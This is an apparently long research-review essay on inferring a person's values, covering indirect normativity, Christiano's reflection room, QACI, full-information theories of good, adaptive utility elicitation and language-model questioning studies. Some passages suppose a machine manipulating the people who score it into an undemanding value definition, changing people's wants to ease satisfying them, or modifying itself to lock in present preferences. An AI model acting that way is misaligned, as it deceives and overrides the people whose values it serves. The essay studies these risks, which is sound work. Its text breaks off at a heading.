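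Ku's criterion that decisions should serve goals seems to favour the second account, because on that account the person acts on their values at the moment of eating. Most people would probably prefer the first. Ku could support it by appealing to the person's higher standards, such as a belief that tomorrow's pain matters as much as today's, provided the elicitor has correctly identified that belief as a standard. Charity also rules out an anti-rational reading, on which the brain's numbers measure how bad each option is and the person always picks the worst.

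Armstrong and Mindermann proved their theorem about behaviour, so it doesn't show that a complete model of a brain is just as ambiguous. The argument about labels is less formal, and the cake example suggests that a brain model is less ambiguous than behaviour. Both still require a normative assumption, which is a premise about the planner when values are inferred from behaviour and part of the rule for matching brain states to beliefs and desires when they are inferred from a brain.

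One reader replied to Armstrong that there might be no part to label as preferences. Observers might calculate preferences from many features of the brain, without the brain ever calculating them itself. Armstrong agreed that attributing preferences to someone is a way of interpreting them, but he thought it might be a natural interpretation once people had defined preferences carefully enough.

Another reader defended simplicity with the example of a hockey match in which the teams switch ends for the second period. If a description of the match keeps each team's aims separate from its skills, only the target has to change. Otherwise, all the players' movements have to be described again. This supports Ku's use of compression by suggesting why a short description of a brain might separate wants from abilities. Armstrong replied that the division that shortens the description most is unlikely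 to be the one that isolates preferences. People find it easy to isolate preferences because they already understand each other's minds, and a machine might not. He regarded this as an open question for experiments.

His own proposal is to add assumptions until only something that is clearly a preference can fit them. For example, preferences change much more slowly than beliefs, and sudden changes in preferences come with large personal crises. People have to supply these assumptions explicitly because observation can reveal only the algorithm. At best, a few assumptions would be enough to sort a brain into plausible modules, but at worst, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even a great many examples wouldn't separate them.

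In the thought experiment, the person's preferences never change, which is a much stronger assumption than slow change. The elicitor can therefore rule out as a value anything in the brain that varies from day to day, including moods, cravings and most beliefs. But the halving of delayed pains may be as constant as the dislike of stomach aches, so the elicitor can't use this test to tell which is the value and which is the mistake.

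## Using the person's own judgement after unlimited reflection

The person who gives the pain of tomorrow's stomach ache half weight might be able to say, after enough thought, whether that is a mistake. An elicitor with unlimited computing power could let them think for as long as they need and then adopt their conclusion, so it would not have to decide which parts of the person are values and which are errors.

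In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano thinks a utility function could probably describe his preferences, but he doubts that it has a simple form and is certain that he doesn't know it. He therefore defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity, which means defining what is good as whatever a specified process of reflection would conclude, instead of listing what is good directly.

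*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains why someone might want an indirect definition. People can identify dog breeds in pictures but can't describe how they do it precisely enough for a computer. Ethical behavior is harder to program because people don't even agree that they know how to act ethically. An indirect definition can refer to an answer that nobody has worked out, just as someone can refer to "the millionth digit of π" without having calculated it.

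### A person alone with an unlimited computer

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tries to define the process of reflection precisely. He starts with a record of how a real person responds to what they see and hear, and takes the simplest model that fits it. In the thought experiment, the elicitor already has such a model because they know the person's policy. The model only has to respond as the person would, so the elicitor doesn't need to find beliefs or desires in it.

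The elicitor then places the modelled person in a hypothetical room with a computer that has no limits on memory or speed. This computer is easy to define because it only has to behave like an ordinary programming language with unlimited memory. The person can think for a thousand years, make copies of themselves to argue with, or simulate whole civilisations and consult their philosophers. The number they eventually type is the utility.

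Christiano designed this for a machine that tries to make the number as high as possible. The person can use the computer to find out what the machine is doing, and type a high number if they approve. To get a utility for every future, the elicitor could instead give the person a description of one complete future, record a number between 0 and 1, reset the person, and repeat with the next future.

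Numbers from separate runs may not share a scale. Suppose the person reads about a future with a cure for dementia, spends a century studying medicine and types 0.7. In another run, they read about a future full of music, spend a century composing and type 0.8. The second number may be higher only because the composer scores more generously than the doctor. If we ask for the whole table of utilities in a single run, the same version of the person scores every future, but that version has to compare all of them.

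Someone with unlimited computing power can also get stuck waiting for a program that never ends, and so never type a number. The elicitor could stop every program after the equivalent of a million years, but Christiano wants the person to be able to run programs of any length eventually. One reader suggested adding a command that reports whether a program will ever stop. This would require more than unlimited computing power, because no computer can do it for every program, even with unlimited time and memory.

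Christiano claimed only that his construction was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if something pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* preferred Christiano's construction to Ku's program because it assumes less about the nature of morality. Ku needs criteria for recognising a person's higher standards in their brain, whereas Christiano lets the person apply whatever standards they have.

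### Finding the person through a file

Another way to specify the person is to point to a moment in their life. Leake, of the research group Orthogonal, proposes doing this with the question–answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. Suppose a person opens a file containing a question, works for a week and saves their answer in a second file. The elicitor asks what the second file would have contained if the first had held a different question, such as "How good is this future?", followed by a description of that future.

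*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes how to make the substitution. The elicitor splits the world into the question file and everything else, replaces the file with other data, and works out what happens next. The files locate the person in history, so the elicitor needs no separate model of the person. The person spends the week at home with their own bed and friends, whereas Christiano's person wakes up in an artificial room. A week is too short for unlimited reflection, but the elicitor can put each answer into the next question, so that the person passes their notes to a fresh version of themselves who starts again on the same Monday. *the QACI alignment plan* lists posts that present QACI as a way to carry out a long reflection.

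The file is hard to find if the elicitor's description of the world mentions only particles. There are countless ways to pick out a pattern that matches the file in the real world, and according to the sketch, nearly all of them will probably return garbage in other worlds. The hope is that the correct ones will outweigh the garbage. Suppose one way in 1,000 is correct and gives 0.9 to a good future and 0.1 to a bad one, while the garbage averages 0.5 for both. The overall averages are then 0.5004 and 0.4996, so the good future scores higher. But if the garbage averages 0.501 for the bad future, the bad future scores higher, with 0.5006.

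Even with exact knowledge of the world, the elicitor needs to specify which patterns count as the same file. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson set out the full mathematics, which they believe includes most of the critical details.

QACI also has the person score actions instead of worlds. *Indirect decision theory* argues that people might have to become very different to judge something as large and complicated as a world, whereas actions are "close to home". The person can also decide how to calculate an action's consequences during their reflection, so this doesn't have to be settled in advance. Scoring actions has less of an advantage with exact foresight, because each action leads to one known future, and the person can't judge the action well without judging that future.

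### The fully informed adviser

Philosophers had already proposed similar definitions of what is good for a person. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives examples of wants that disappear with better information. A thirsty man stops wanting a glass when he learns it contains poison, and someone who wants to see a man hanged changes their mind on learning that the man is the defence attorney. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail.

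According to full-information accounts, as Norlin (1995) summarises them, what is good for a person is roughly what they would want for themselves if they fully understood their situation and the lives open to them. They would have to understand these lives imaginatively as well as intellectually. The informed version of the person advises the actual one.

The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a more careful version. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes it as the view that something is good for me if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. This wording matters because my fully informed self has different needs from mine. Someone who knows every street in Lisbon doesn't want a map of the city, but they would want their uninformed self to have one.

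Shemmer objects that the adviser can't want a person to want something that would be irrational for them to want. Suppose the adviser knows that a job in a lighthouse would make the person happy, but the person has no reason to think so. Whether the adviser can reasonably want them to want the job depends on whether it can communicate the reason to them. The elicitor can avoid this problem by asking what the adviser would want to happen, since an agent can then act on the answer without the person first wanting that outcome.

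Most philosophers who define a person's good in this way think the adviser's response makes something good for that person, rather than detecting that it already was. A passage in *Against utilitarianism*, a forum discussion of Sobel's work, describes them as treating the response as "constituting the relevant normative fact". On this view, there are no correct answers until someone has chosen a process of reflection, so the elicitor can't test a process by comparing its results with correct answers.

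### Can one person compare every life?

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. A central problem, which Rosati (1995) also raises, is that the adviser would need a single viewpoint from which to compare all the lives the person could lead. Rosati wonders whether people can evaluate these lives except from within them, although only an evaluation from outside seems able to determine what is really good for the person.

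Consider life as a monk and life as a nightclub owner. The monk finds a silent evening absorbing, and the owner finds it unbearable. Someone with the monk's tastes can't appreciate the club, and someone with the owner's tastes can't appreciate the silence. Someone with both sets of tastes would not experience either life as the person living it does.

If the adviser lives the lives one after another, memories of the earlier lives will affect the later ones. Someone who opens a nightclub after forty years in a monastery remembers the monastery, but the life they were supposed to sample is that of an owner with no such memory. The elicitor could erase the memories of each life before the next begins, then restore them all at the end. Whoever receives these memories would still have to compare them, using tastes that may belong to the monk, the owner or neither.

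People do make such comparisons. Someone who has lived in a city and in a village can usually say which they preferred, even though they were a slightly different person in each. This reply is reasonable when the two lives leave most of the person's tastes intact. It is less convincing for the monk and the nightclub owner, because much of the difference between their lives is in what each has come to enjoy.

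An adviser with unlimited computing power could create a copy of the person to live each possible life and report on it, so no single mind would have to live them all. But combining the reports would still require a common scale or a voting rule, and someone would have to choose it. Ku's program has the same difficulty when it combines the utility functions of a person's many continuations.

Requiring a number can hide the person's inability to compare two outcomes. One reader of Christiano's post doubted that a number could express everything the person might conclude. After a thousand years of reflection, the person might still be unable to compare a surgeon's life with a cellist's, but they would have to type a number for each.

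Murphy (1999) quotes another of Sobel's objections, that full information removes limits that "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A man may treasure the only book his father gave him partly because he has one father and will read only a few thousand books. An adviser who has read every book and lived with a million possible fathers may no longer see why anyone would treasure it.

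Rosati also argues that the adviser's judgements lack authority over the actual person. As Beaulieu (1997) explains her argument, full-information accounts identify people with their present motivations, but people can have ideals that conflict with those motivations. For example, someone with a quick temper may want to be patient. Beaulieu replies that personal ideals are part of a person's motivations, so the adviser can take them into account. This is a good answer to the charge that the theory leaves ideals out, but the adviser still has to weigh the ideal against the temper, and more information about the world won't determine the weights.

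### Is it still the person's judgement?

*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces theories that base a person's good on their desires to the intuition that the standards for judging someone's life must be their own, or at least not completely alien to them. Unlimited reflection might produce a judge whose standards are completely alien to the original person. To understand every possible future, the person would need a far larger memory and concepts that no human has. The resulting judge might recommend a world full of something they can't explain to the original person, who couldn't tell whether the judge had discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

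Asking the person afterwards whether they approve of the process doesn't help much, because many different processes would pass this test. Suppose everyone who reads a certain war memoir comes to admire war, even pacifists. A pacifist who reads it will probably be glad to have read it. Successful brainwashing can also leave people grateful for it.

Asking the pacifist beforehand protects their mistakes as well as their present values. They might refuse to read the memoir because they know it would change them, even if it contains only true statements and good arguments. The commenter on Ku's talk suspected that status games make many people want to freeze their moral views against further reflection. Someone like this might choose not to reflect at all, and the elicitor would then have to decide whether to respect that choice or make them reflect anyway.

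The person's preferences can still change during reflection, because the assumption that they never change applies only to the actual person. Reflection could not correct preferences if it always left them as they were. Ku's program gives less weight to continuations that no longer resemble the person. Christiano's construction has no such safeguard unless the person sets one up.

Christiano later described a process in which the person is less likely to drift. In *Humans consulting HCH*, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates what they would say. The imitated person can consult a similar machine, and so on without end. If each version works for only an hour, none has time to change much, but they have to divide large questions into parts that each take at most an hour. At the time, Christiano considered this the best precisely specified model of a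 human's "enlightened judgment", though he also called it problematic.

Selfish preferences cause a different problem. If the person cares mostly about their own comfort, their copy in the room will care mostly about the copy's comfort. One reader of Christiano's post pointed out that selfish simulated people would make a machine serve them instead of the person it was supposed to help. In Railton's formula, the adviser considers the actual person's situation, but a thoroughly selfish copy might not care what happens to that person.

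### The order of information

Two versions of a person can learn the same facts in a different order and reach different conclusions. Suppose someone divides their concern equally between their family and strangers. Book A moves the family's share halfway towards 100%, and book B moves it halfway towards zero. If they read A first, the share goes from 50% to 75% and then to 37.5%. If they read B first, it goes from 50% to 25% and then to 62.5%.

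Rereading the books does not remove the difference. If the person keeps switching between them, the family's share eventually alternates between two-thirds and one-third, so the person's final view depends on which book they read last.

An unlimited computer could try every order, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them for twenty books. But the elicitor would still have to combine the results. Averaging the two orders in the example gives the family 50%, as if the person had never read either book. Asking the person which order they trust doesn't help if their answer also depends on what they have read.

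Christiano would let the reflection continue until he expects it to have converged. *Implementing our considered judgment* defines precisely what it means for further reflection to change nothing. A person has a few days to answer each question and can consult a device that also answers questions. If their answers always match the device's, the device represents their considered judgement. At least one such device always exists, provided it may answer at random.

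More than one device may match the person's answers, however. Suppose someone isn't sure whether to keep a promise to a dead friend, and decides to repeat whatever the device says. A device that says yes matches their answer, and so does one that says no. If someone always contradicts the device, the only match is a device that says yes half the time. That result is stable but barely counts as a judgement.

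Different orders and processes of reflection may still lead to many of the same preferences. Hardly any version of an ordinary person would come to prefer a future of pointless torture to one of contented friendship. The elicitor could keep only the comparisons on which every version agrees, but the ranking would then be incomplete.

### A score that is easy to raise

A reader commented on Christiano's post that the person might also choose a goal because it is easy to satisfy. The person in the room has enough computing power to simulate the machine that will act on their number, and the machine can reason about what they will see in the simulation. It might behave so as to lead them to adopt an undemanding definition of value, such as one that gives the highest score to any world where everyone is asleep. The reader thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

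Another reader answered that the process should take no input from the machine and should avoid simulating it or any other dangerous mind. The machine's job is to improve the world's score, which doesn't require influencing the people who decide how to score it. The first reader accepted that this danger was part of the same problem as the other risks of running dangerous programs in the room.

Leake's version uses a fixed calculation that ignores all input, so the machine can't change the result. Christiano allowed the person to simulate the machine because this lets them control its behaviour in detail, but the simulation also gives the machine a way to influence them.

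In the thought experiment, the elicitor can complete the table of utilities before any agent acts on it, and has no reason to prefer high numbers. But the person can still spoil the table on their own. Another reader imagined someone using the computer to create an attractive companion, then moving on to stronger pleasures and putting off the task forever. If they eventually returned to it, they might be so contented that they typed 1 for every future. The elicitor would then have a valid utility function, but one describing someone indifferent between all futures.

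The same reader compared the process to kidnapping someone and making them spend their life on one moral question. After ten years, the prisoner might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would probably start by making their surroundings extremely pleasant and creating a community to work with. Another commenter thought this was far too much for one person, who would have to organise a productive society of copies and keep everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. Someone else doubted that a village fool could manage the process, and asked how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent person would do better.

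### Trusting the process

The elicitor's lookup table already contains the number the person would finally type, even after a thousand years in Christiano's room. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore also applies to reflection. A person who always acted against their own values would type low numbers for the futures they valued most.

To use the number, the elicitor has to assume that the person's judgement after this process is authoritative and that any behaviour that conflicts with it is a mistake. This normative assumption replaces a detailed theory of human error. In the hidden cake example, the elicitor can use the person's final view about eating cake without knowing whether the person discounts the stomach ache too heavily or has odd tastes. However, the elicitor also has to trust the conditions in which the person reached that view.

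One way to choose those conditions is to ask the person. A commenter on the forum series on value learning suggested doing this in two stages. In the first, the elicitor learns only how the person wants their life to go while they work out their values. They might want a safe and supportive place to think and talk to others, with help from a machine but no strong pressure from it. In the second, the elicitor predicts what such lives would be like and learns the full utility function only from those lives.

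A critic pointed out in reply that this proposal contains its own theory of mistakes, because it assumes that people can be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. They might be wrong about that too. For example, someone might say they want to be free from manipulation when they would be better off letting a machine argue with them about what they care about.

The commenter admitted they were "almost certainly" mistaken about how they wanted their life to go. They wanted freedom from manipulation only because they didn't know how to let a machine influence their values safely. If they had known, they might have let it, and avoided the trouble and risk of working out their values alone. The critic agreed that the method would therefore not find the person's true utility function, but thought it might come close enough for a great future.

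## When computing power is limited

An elicitor with an ordinary computer cannot store the person's complete policy, let alone simulate them thinking for a thousand years. The elicitor has to question the actual person instead. Each question takes the person's time and tires them, so the elicitor has to decide which ones are worth asking. We can still assume unchanging preferences and perfect foresight, although most research on choosing questions also allows for chance.

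### Choosing the next question

Take the woman who could stay in her parents' town or accept a job by the sea. The elicitor thinks there is a 60% chance that she values the sea at 10 and the town at 4, and a 40% chance that she values the sea at 2 and the town at 8. Without asking her anything, the elicitor would choose the sea, which has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, compared with 5.6 for the town.

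A trial month by the sea would show which it is. The elicitor would then choose the right place in either case, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. The trial is therefore worth 2.4, and if its expense and trouble would lower her utility by more than that, she is better off without it.

A quick question takes less computing power, but the answer is less reliable. Suppose her answer is right four times in five. She will say "town" 44% of the time, and the elicitor should then be 73% sure that she really prefers the town, which is enough to switch to it. Averaged over both possible answers, the expected utility is 8.0, so the question is worth 1.2. Asking whether she would like to live in the mountains is worth nothing if there is no job there, however much the answer would reveal about her.

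*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applies this method to prenatal testing. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or neither, and then decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. The more accurate test is riskier, but doctors can do it earlier. The best choice depends heavily on how she feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, yet doctors often recommended testing to every woman over 35.

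The model had 108 possible outcomes. For each question, the woman said whether she would prefer one outcome for certain or a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The program started from the range of utilities found among other women, then repeatedly asked the question with the highest value and updated its estimate. It stopped when the expected loss from acting on its estimate fell below a threshold. Chajewska and colleagues also proved that the best question about an outcome always tests a utility at which two courses of action tie, so the program needs to check only a short list of questions.

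The test used utility functions from 51 pregnant women, collected for an earlier study. Four-fifths of these were used to estimate the starting range and the rest to test the program, and this was repeated until each fifth had been tested. With the looser of two thresholds, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. With the stricter one it needed an average of 5.9 to 9.0, and it never asked more than 16. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 with the looser threshold and at most 0.015 with the stricter one.

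Some recommendations were much worse than average. With the looser threshold, one woman would have lost 0.28, more than a quarter of the scale. Chajewska and colleagues also assumed in their evaluation that the recorded utilities were correct, although they note that different ways of asking can produce very different utilities for the same person. And after three questions, the program has very little information about a woman's utility function. It has enough to recommend a test, but a decision about where she should live would require new questions.

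### Questions that only help together

An elicitor that values one question at a time can stop asking questions too early. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with seven outcomes. Six of them can be pictured as villages around a lake. The person loves two neighbouring villages, at about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, at about 0.05, but the elicitor doesn't know which two they love. Each of six housing schemes assigns people to one of two neighbouring villages by coin toss. A seventh option is a town that the person values at about 0.75.

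With no information, every scheme is worth 0.35 on average, so the elicitor chooses the town. Suppose the elicitor asks about one village and the person loves it. The second village they love could be on either side, so the better scheme is worth 0.95 if the elicitor guesses the side correctly and 0.5 if not. The average is 0.725, which is still less than the town is worth. If the person dislikes the village, no scheme is worth more than that. No single answer can change the decision, so an elicitor who looks one question ahead asks nothing.

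Two or three well-chosen questions would always identify the pair and raise the result from 0.75 to 0.95. Boutilier deducts 0.02 for each question, so asking them is easily worthwhile, even with the small chance of a wrong answer that he allows for.

Boutilier therefore treats elicitation as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the elicitor either asks another question, which carries a penalty, or stops and acts. The person's hidden utility function stays the same, as in the thought experiment, and only the elicitor's beliefs about it change. The best first question begins the best complete plan, including what to ask after each possible answer.

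But planning questions takes computing power too. For a problem with four outcomes and six possible decisions, Boutilier's program took over three hours to prepare on a computer of the time. It could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. Because it only approximated the value of each plan, it sometimes asked pointless questions or got stuck in a loop. An elicitor with unlimited computing power could find the perfect plan but wouldn't need it, since they could look up the answers.

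### Deciding without probabilities

The elicitor may have no good reason to say that there is a 60% chance the woman prefers the sea. Minimax regret is a rule for choosing without such probabilities. The elicitor keeps every utility function that fits her answers so far. For each option, they work out the most utility she could lose by getting it instead of her best option, then choose the option with the smallest maximum loss.

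Suppose the woman could also live in a village halfway between the sea and the town:

| Option | If she prefers the sea | If she prefers the town | Expected utility at 60% and 40% | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 6 |
| Town | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Village | 7 | 5 | 6.2 | 3 |

The sea has the highest expected utility, but minimax regret selects the village, because she can't lose more than 3 there. The elicitor can stop asking as soon as the largest possible loss is small enough to accept, even if many utility functions still fit her answers.

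Wang and Boutilier compare several ways of choosing lottery questions to shrink this loss with as few questions as possible. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) applies the rule to products with many possible configurations, where people find it burdensome to state their preferences in full.

The rule protects the person from the elicitor's bad guesses about the probabilities, but one far-fetched utility function can determine the choice. The elicitor will avoid the village if they can't rule out that the woman hates it enough to value it at −20, however unlikely that is. The guarantee also depends on taking her answers as evidence of what she wants. If they could equally well be mistakes, no answer rules out any utility function, and the largest possible loss never shrinks.

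### Asking with a language model

These methods need a list of possible questions and a way to calculate what each answer would imply. Language models can supply both in ordinary words, which has renewed interest in the subject. In *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), a language model generates hypotheses about what the person has in mind, discards those that conflict with earlier answers, and proposes questions. The program then asks the question that is expected to reduce uncertainty the most.

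They illustrate this with the game of 20 Questions. The model's remaining candidates are men from the twentieth century, such as Elvis Presley and Hugh Laurie. On a scale where an even chance of yes or no counts as 1, the model's uncertainty about the answer to "Is this person European?" is 0.97. Only 0.17 would remain if the man's identity were given, so the question is worth 0.80. The uncertainty about whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as high, at 0.89, but 0.88 would remain even if his identity were given, so that question is worth only 0.01.

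Choosing questions this way raised the success rate at the game by an average of 37.4 percentage points over just telling the model to ask good questions. It also improved film recommendations. Choudhury and colleagues found that even strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o, often suggested answers that the conversation had already ruled out, and became too confident too soon, which is why checking the hypotheses against earlier answers matters.

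Unlike a player of 20 Questions, someone who can't compare life as a surgeon with life as a cellist has no definite answer in mind. Reducing uncertainty is also a different aim from making a better decision. A question about the mountains might reveal a lot about the woman without changing where she should live.

More recent work addresses parts of this problem. *VISTA* (2026) selects the survey questions whose answers should best predict the person's responses to particular later questions, rather than those that reveal the most about the person in general. It stops early once it has enough information. *CA-BED* (2026) plans over several turns of a conversation, which can help with cases like the villages around the lake. The choice of elicitor can also affect the result. In the simulations of *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026), language models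 had their own tendencies in what information they sought, and these shaped the sequence of questions.

Current models still have trouble telling when they can stop asking questions. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act*, gave models tasks such as choosing an apartment for a group when one of the group's preferences is missing. If the same apartment is best whatever that preference is, the model should choose it. Otherwise, it should ask. In other tasks, no apartment met every requirement, so the model had to propose relaxing one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of 4,320 tasks. It made 303 of its 321 errors in the half of the tasks where it already had enough information to act, failing about 14% of those tasks and under 1% of the others.

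Some of these errors came from the instructions. In separate pairs of tasks, one task required action and the other required a question or a change to the requirements. Astra got both right in 76.67% of pairs, which rose to 98.33% when Li and colleagues spelled out what each type of response had to contain. So the experiment shows only that the model often fails to recognise an unnecessary question under ordinary instructions, not that it is unable to.

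### Errors that look like preferences

So far, only the elicitor has had limited computing power. The person has limits too, and someone who lacks the time or ability to think a choice through can appear to want things they don't.

Suppose a man must say whether the trillionth digit of π is even, and will lose £1,000 if he is wrong. He says it is even, but it is odd. An elicitor who assumes the man reasons perfectly must conclude that he knew the digit and wanted to lose the money. Yet if someone offers to take £1,000 from him, he refuses. The elicitor can still reconcile the two choices by concluding that the man likes losing money on mathematical questions.

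A more sensible elicitor assumes the man guessed. He would then be wrong half the time whether he wants to keep the money or lose it, so his wrong answer is no evidence of what he wants. His response to the simple offer is good evidence, because he could easily work out what would follow from accepting it. More generally, an elicitor who allows for limited thinking should give more weight to choices the person could think through.

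To apply this beyond π, the elicitor needs a model of which choices are hard for people. One idea is to treat the person as an ideal reasoner whose programs are limited in length and running time, then look for the utility function that such a reasoner would be pursuing. But people probably make different mistakes from this reasoner. They recognise a friend's face at once, which took programmers decades to reproduce, yet they make mistakes adding up a restaurant bill. If the elicitor overestimates how hard a choice was, they will dismiss a real preference as confusion. For example, a woman who turns down a complicated pension may not have understood it, or may have understood it and disliked it.

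Kosoy thought that a good method could explain people's errors by their limited thinking, and gave an example about medicine. Someone who is initially 90% confident in homeopathy sees the result of a controlled trial that supports conventional medicine. They take the homeopathic pill if they have no time to consider what the trial implies, but with enough time they may work out that the trial is a good guide to which pill works, and take the conventional one. A single goal, taking whichever pill works, explains both choices. The elicitor can therefore infer that the person would be better off with the conventional pill, even if they usually take the homeopathic one.

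Kosoy admitted having no complete argument that this kind of model fits human reasoning. The model may also overfit, because an elicitor who can adjust both the person's goals and their starting beliefs can explain almost any behavior. Observation alone can't show that an error came from too little thinking, so that explanation is also a normative assumption.

### Testing a model of fallible people

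*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that infers a person's preferences while allowing for false beliefs and for discounting that makes people reverse their plans. The program does not limit how much the person can compute, so it covers only some of the errors that real people make.

In the simulation, people walk around a small town looking for somewhere to eat. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Both discount the future in the same way, so a donut becomes more tempting as they get closer to it, but only Beth predicts that she would give in.

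The program calculates how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error are, given the route. Beth's route also passes a closed noodle shop. She may have been going there for noodles if she thought it was open, but if she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of whether she likes them.

More thinking would only partly help Alice. She could work out in advance that she would give in at the donut shop, and would then plan as Beth does. But Beth still has to take the longer route, because predicting a temptation doesn't remove it. An elicitor who attributes every error to limited thinking would have trouble explaining Beth's detour.

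Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the town well and had previously gone to the café. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the two routes. In another, people without this background explained the routes, 31 for Alice's and 40 for Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program's three most likely kinds of explanation matched theirs.

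In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone eat at the donut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so, with a margin of error of 7 points. A program that allowed only for random error concluded that the person preferred the donut shop, because they chose it more often.

The program came close to the human judges, but the judges were almost evenly divided, and the margin of error includes an exact tie. Their judgements are a weak standard for what the walker really prefers, and Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to human judgement as a test. The results do show that a program can make the sort of allowances that people make for each other, at least in a very simple town.

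### Estimating the result of an ideal procedure

If nobody can run the ideal procedures of the earlier sections, the elicitor could estimate their results. Someone who can't calculate the trillionth digit of π can still say that it has about a 10% chance of being 7. Similarly, a machine could estimate how a person would rate a future after a thousand years of reflection. If it estimates that one future is equally likely to be rated 0.9 or 0.1, and that another would almost certainly be rated 0.6, it should choose the second, because the first averages only 0.5. Christiano intends his own definition to be used this way. The machine would only have to act well given its uncertainty about the outcome of the reflection, without predicting that outcome exactly.

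Armstrong makes a similar argument about his synthesis of partial preferences. The full procedure would need a perfect model of the person's brain and millions of hypothetical questions. He expects a real machine's estimate to differ from the true result in many formal respects, but thinks it could still be good enough to avoid disasters. Suppose a machine considers ending all human relationships because they sometimes cause pain. People can see immediately that hardly anyone's preferences, properly combined, would favour total loneliness, so a much more intelligent machine can see it too and will reject the plan.

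Armstrong adds that arguments of this type need care. One reader objected that the procedure is separate from the machine, so if the procedure produces a bad utility function and someone hands it to the machine, the machine's intelligence does nothing to correct it. Armstrong explained that he meant the machine to work towards the ideal definition itself, using whatever approximations the definition allows. That answers the objection if the definition is right, but if it is wrong, a more intelligent machine will only estimate the wrong answer more accurately. The argument also applies best to failures that people would recognise, and less well to a future so unfamiliar that nobody could tell whether it was a failure.

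The estimate is also very hard to check, because no event shows whether a machine has correctly estimated what a person would value after ideal reflection. By contrast, a chess program with bad estimates of positions loses games, and a prediction of what someone will do tomorrow can be checked tomorrow. The reader whose doubts about inferring values Kosoy had answered considered this lack of feedback one of the main difficulties. Without feedback, researchers would more or less have to get the whole science of the mind right at the first attempt. The same reader saw some promise in a more cautious method, which would keep a whole class of models of human error and choose what does tolerably well under the worst of them, much as minimax regret does with utility functions.

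Armstrong replies to worries about approximation that a definition at least gives the word "error" a meaning. If someone lies about what they want, their words don't match the preferences in their own mind, and the definition explains why the elicitor should disregard those words. Someone who only collects fixes for known problems has no such explanation, and won't know what to do about a problem that isn't on the list. This is an advantage, but the definition doesn't help anyone notice errors.

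Kosoy agreed that testing was very hard and suggested a partial check, using a powerful mathematical program to work out how the utility function ranks some simple, precisely described situations. If it ranked a world of pointless torture above one of contented friendship, something would clearly be wrong. Passing such tests would be more convincing if there were already good theoretical reasons to trust the function. But only simple situations can be described precisely enough to test, and a utility function could rank all of those sensibly yet give its highest score to a complicated future that the person would hate.

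## When the person's preferences change

A person might hate a future today and love it once they are living in it. Suppose a man lives in a village and rates village life 10 and city life 4. The elicitor can foresee that if he moved to the city, he would rate village life 2 and city life 12. Adding his present and later ratings favours the city by 16 to 12.

The sum is meaningful only if both sets of ratings use the same unit, a problem that assuming a single person was supposed to remove. Halving the later ratings to 1 and 6 doesn't change the preferences they represent, but it makes the village's total 11 and the city's 10.

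The sum also counts a self who may never exist, because if the man stays, nobody ever rates the quiet life 2. The elicitor could instead value each year by the man's ratings in that year. If his tastes change after his first year in the city, moving is worth 4 in that year and 12 in every later one, while staying is worth 10 a year. Both total 40 after four years, and moving is ahead after that.

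Having the man rate complete futures doesn't resolve the conflict between his earlier and later preferences. His 4 for the complete future "move to the city and come to love it" may already allow for his later enjoyment. But his later self, with the same information, can rank the same two futures in the opposite order.

### Changing the person instead of the world

Armstrong and Mindermann's worry that a machine might replace hard-to-satisfy wants with easier ones also applies here. An agent that has to satisfy the man's later preferences could do so by finding him a good flat or by making him content with a cupboard.

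Wei Dai, in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, considers a machine that serves the preferences people have at the time of each decision. Such a machine has no reason to change people's preferences. But today's preferences would be better satisfied if it never served tomorrow's, so it would modify itself to follow today's permanently. In the example, the man's current ratings give each of his years in the city only 4, so the agent would rather commit to the village now than help him leave in ten years.

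An elicitor can also change someone's preferences without meaning to. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. Asking someone to choose between two futures may therefore create some of the preference that the elicitor records.

### Eight rules for the agent

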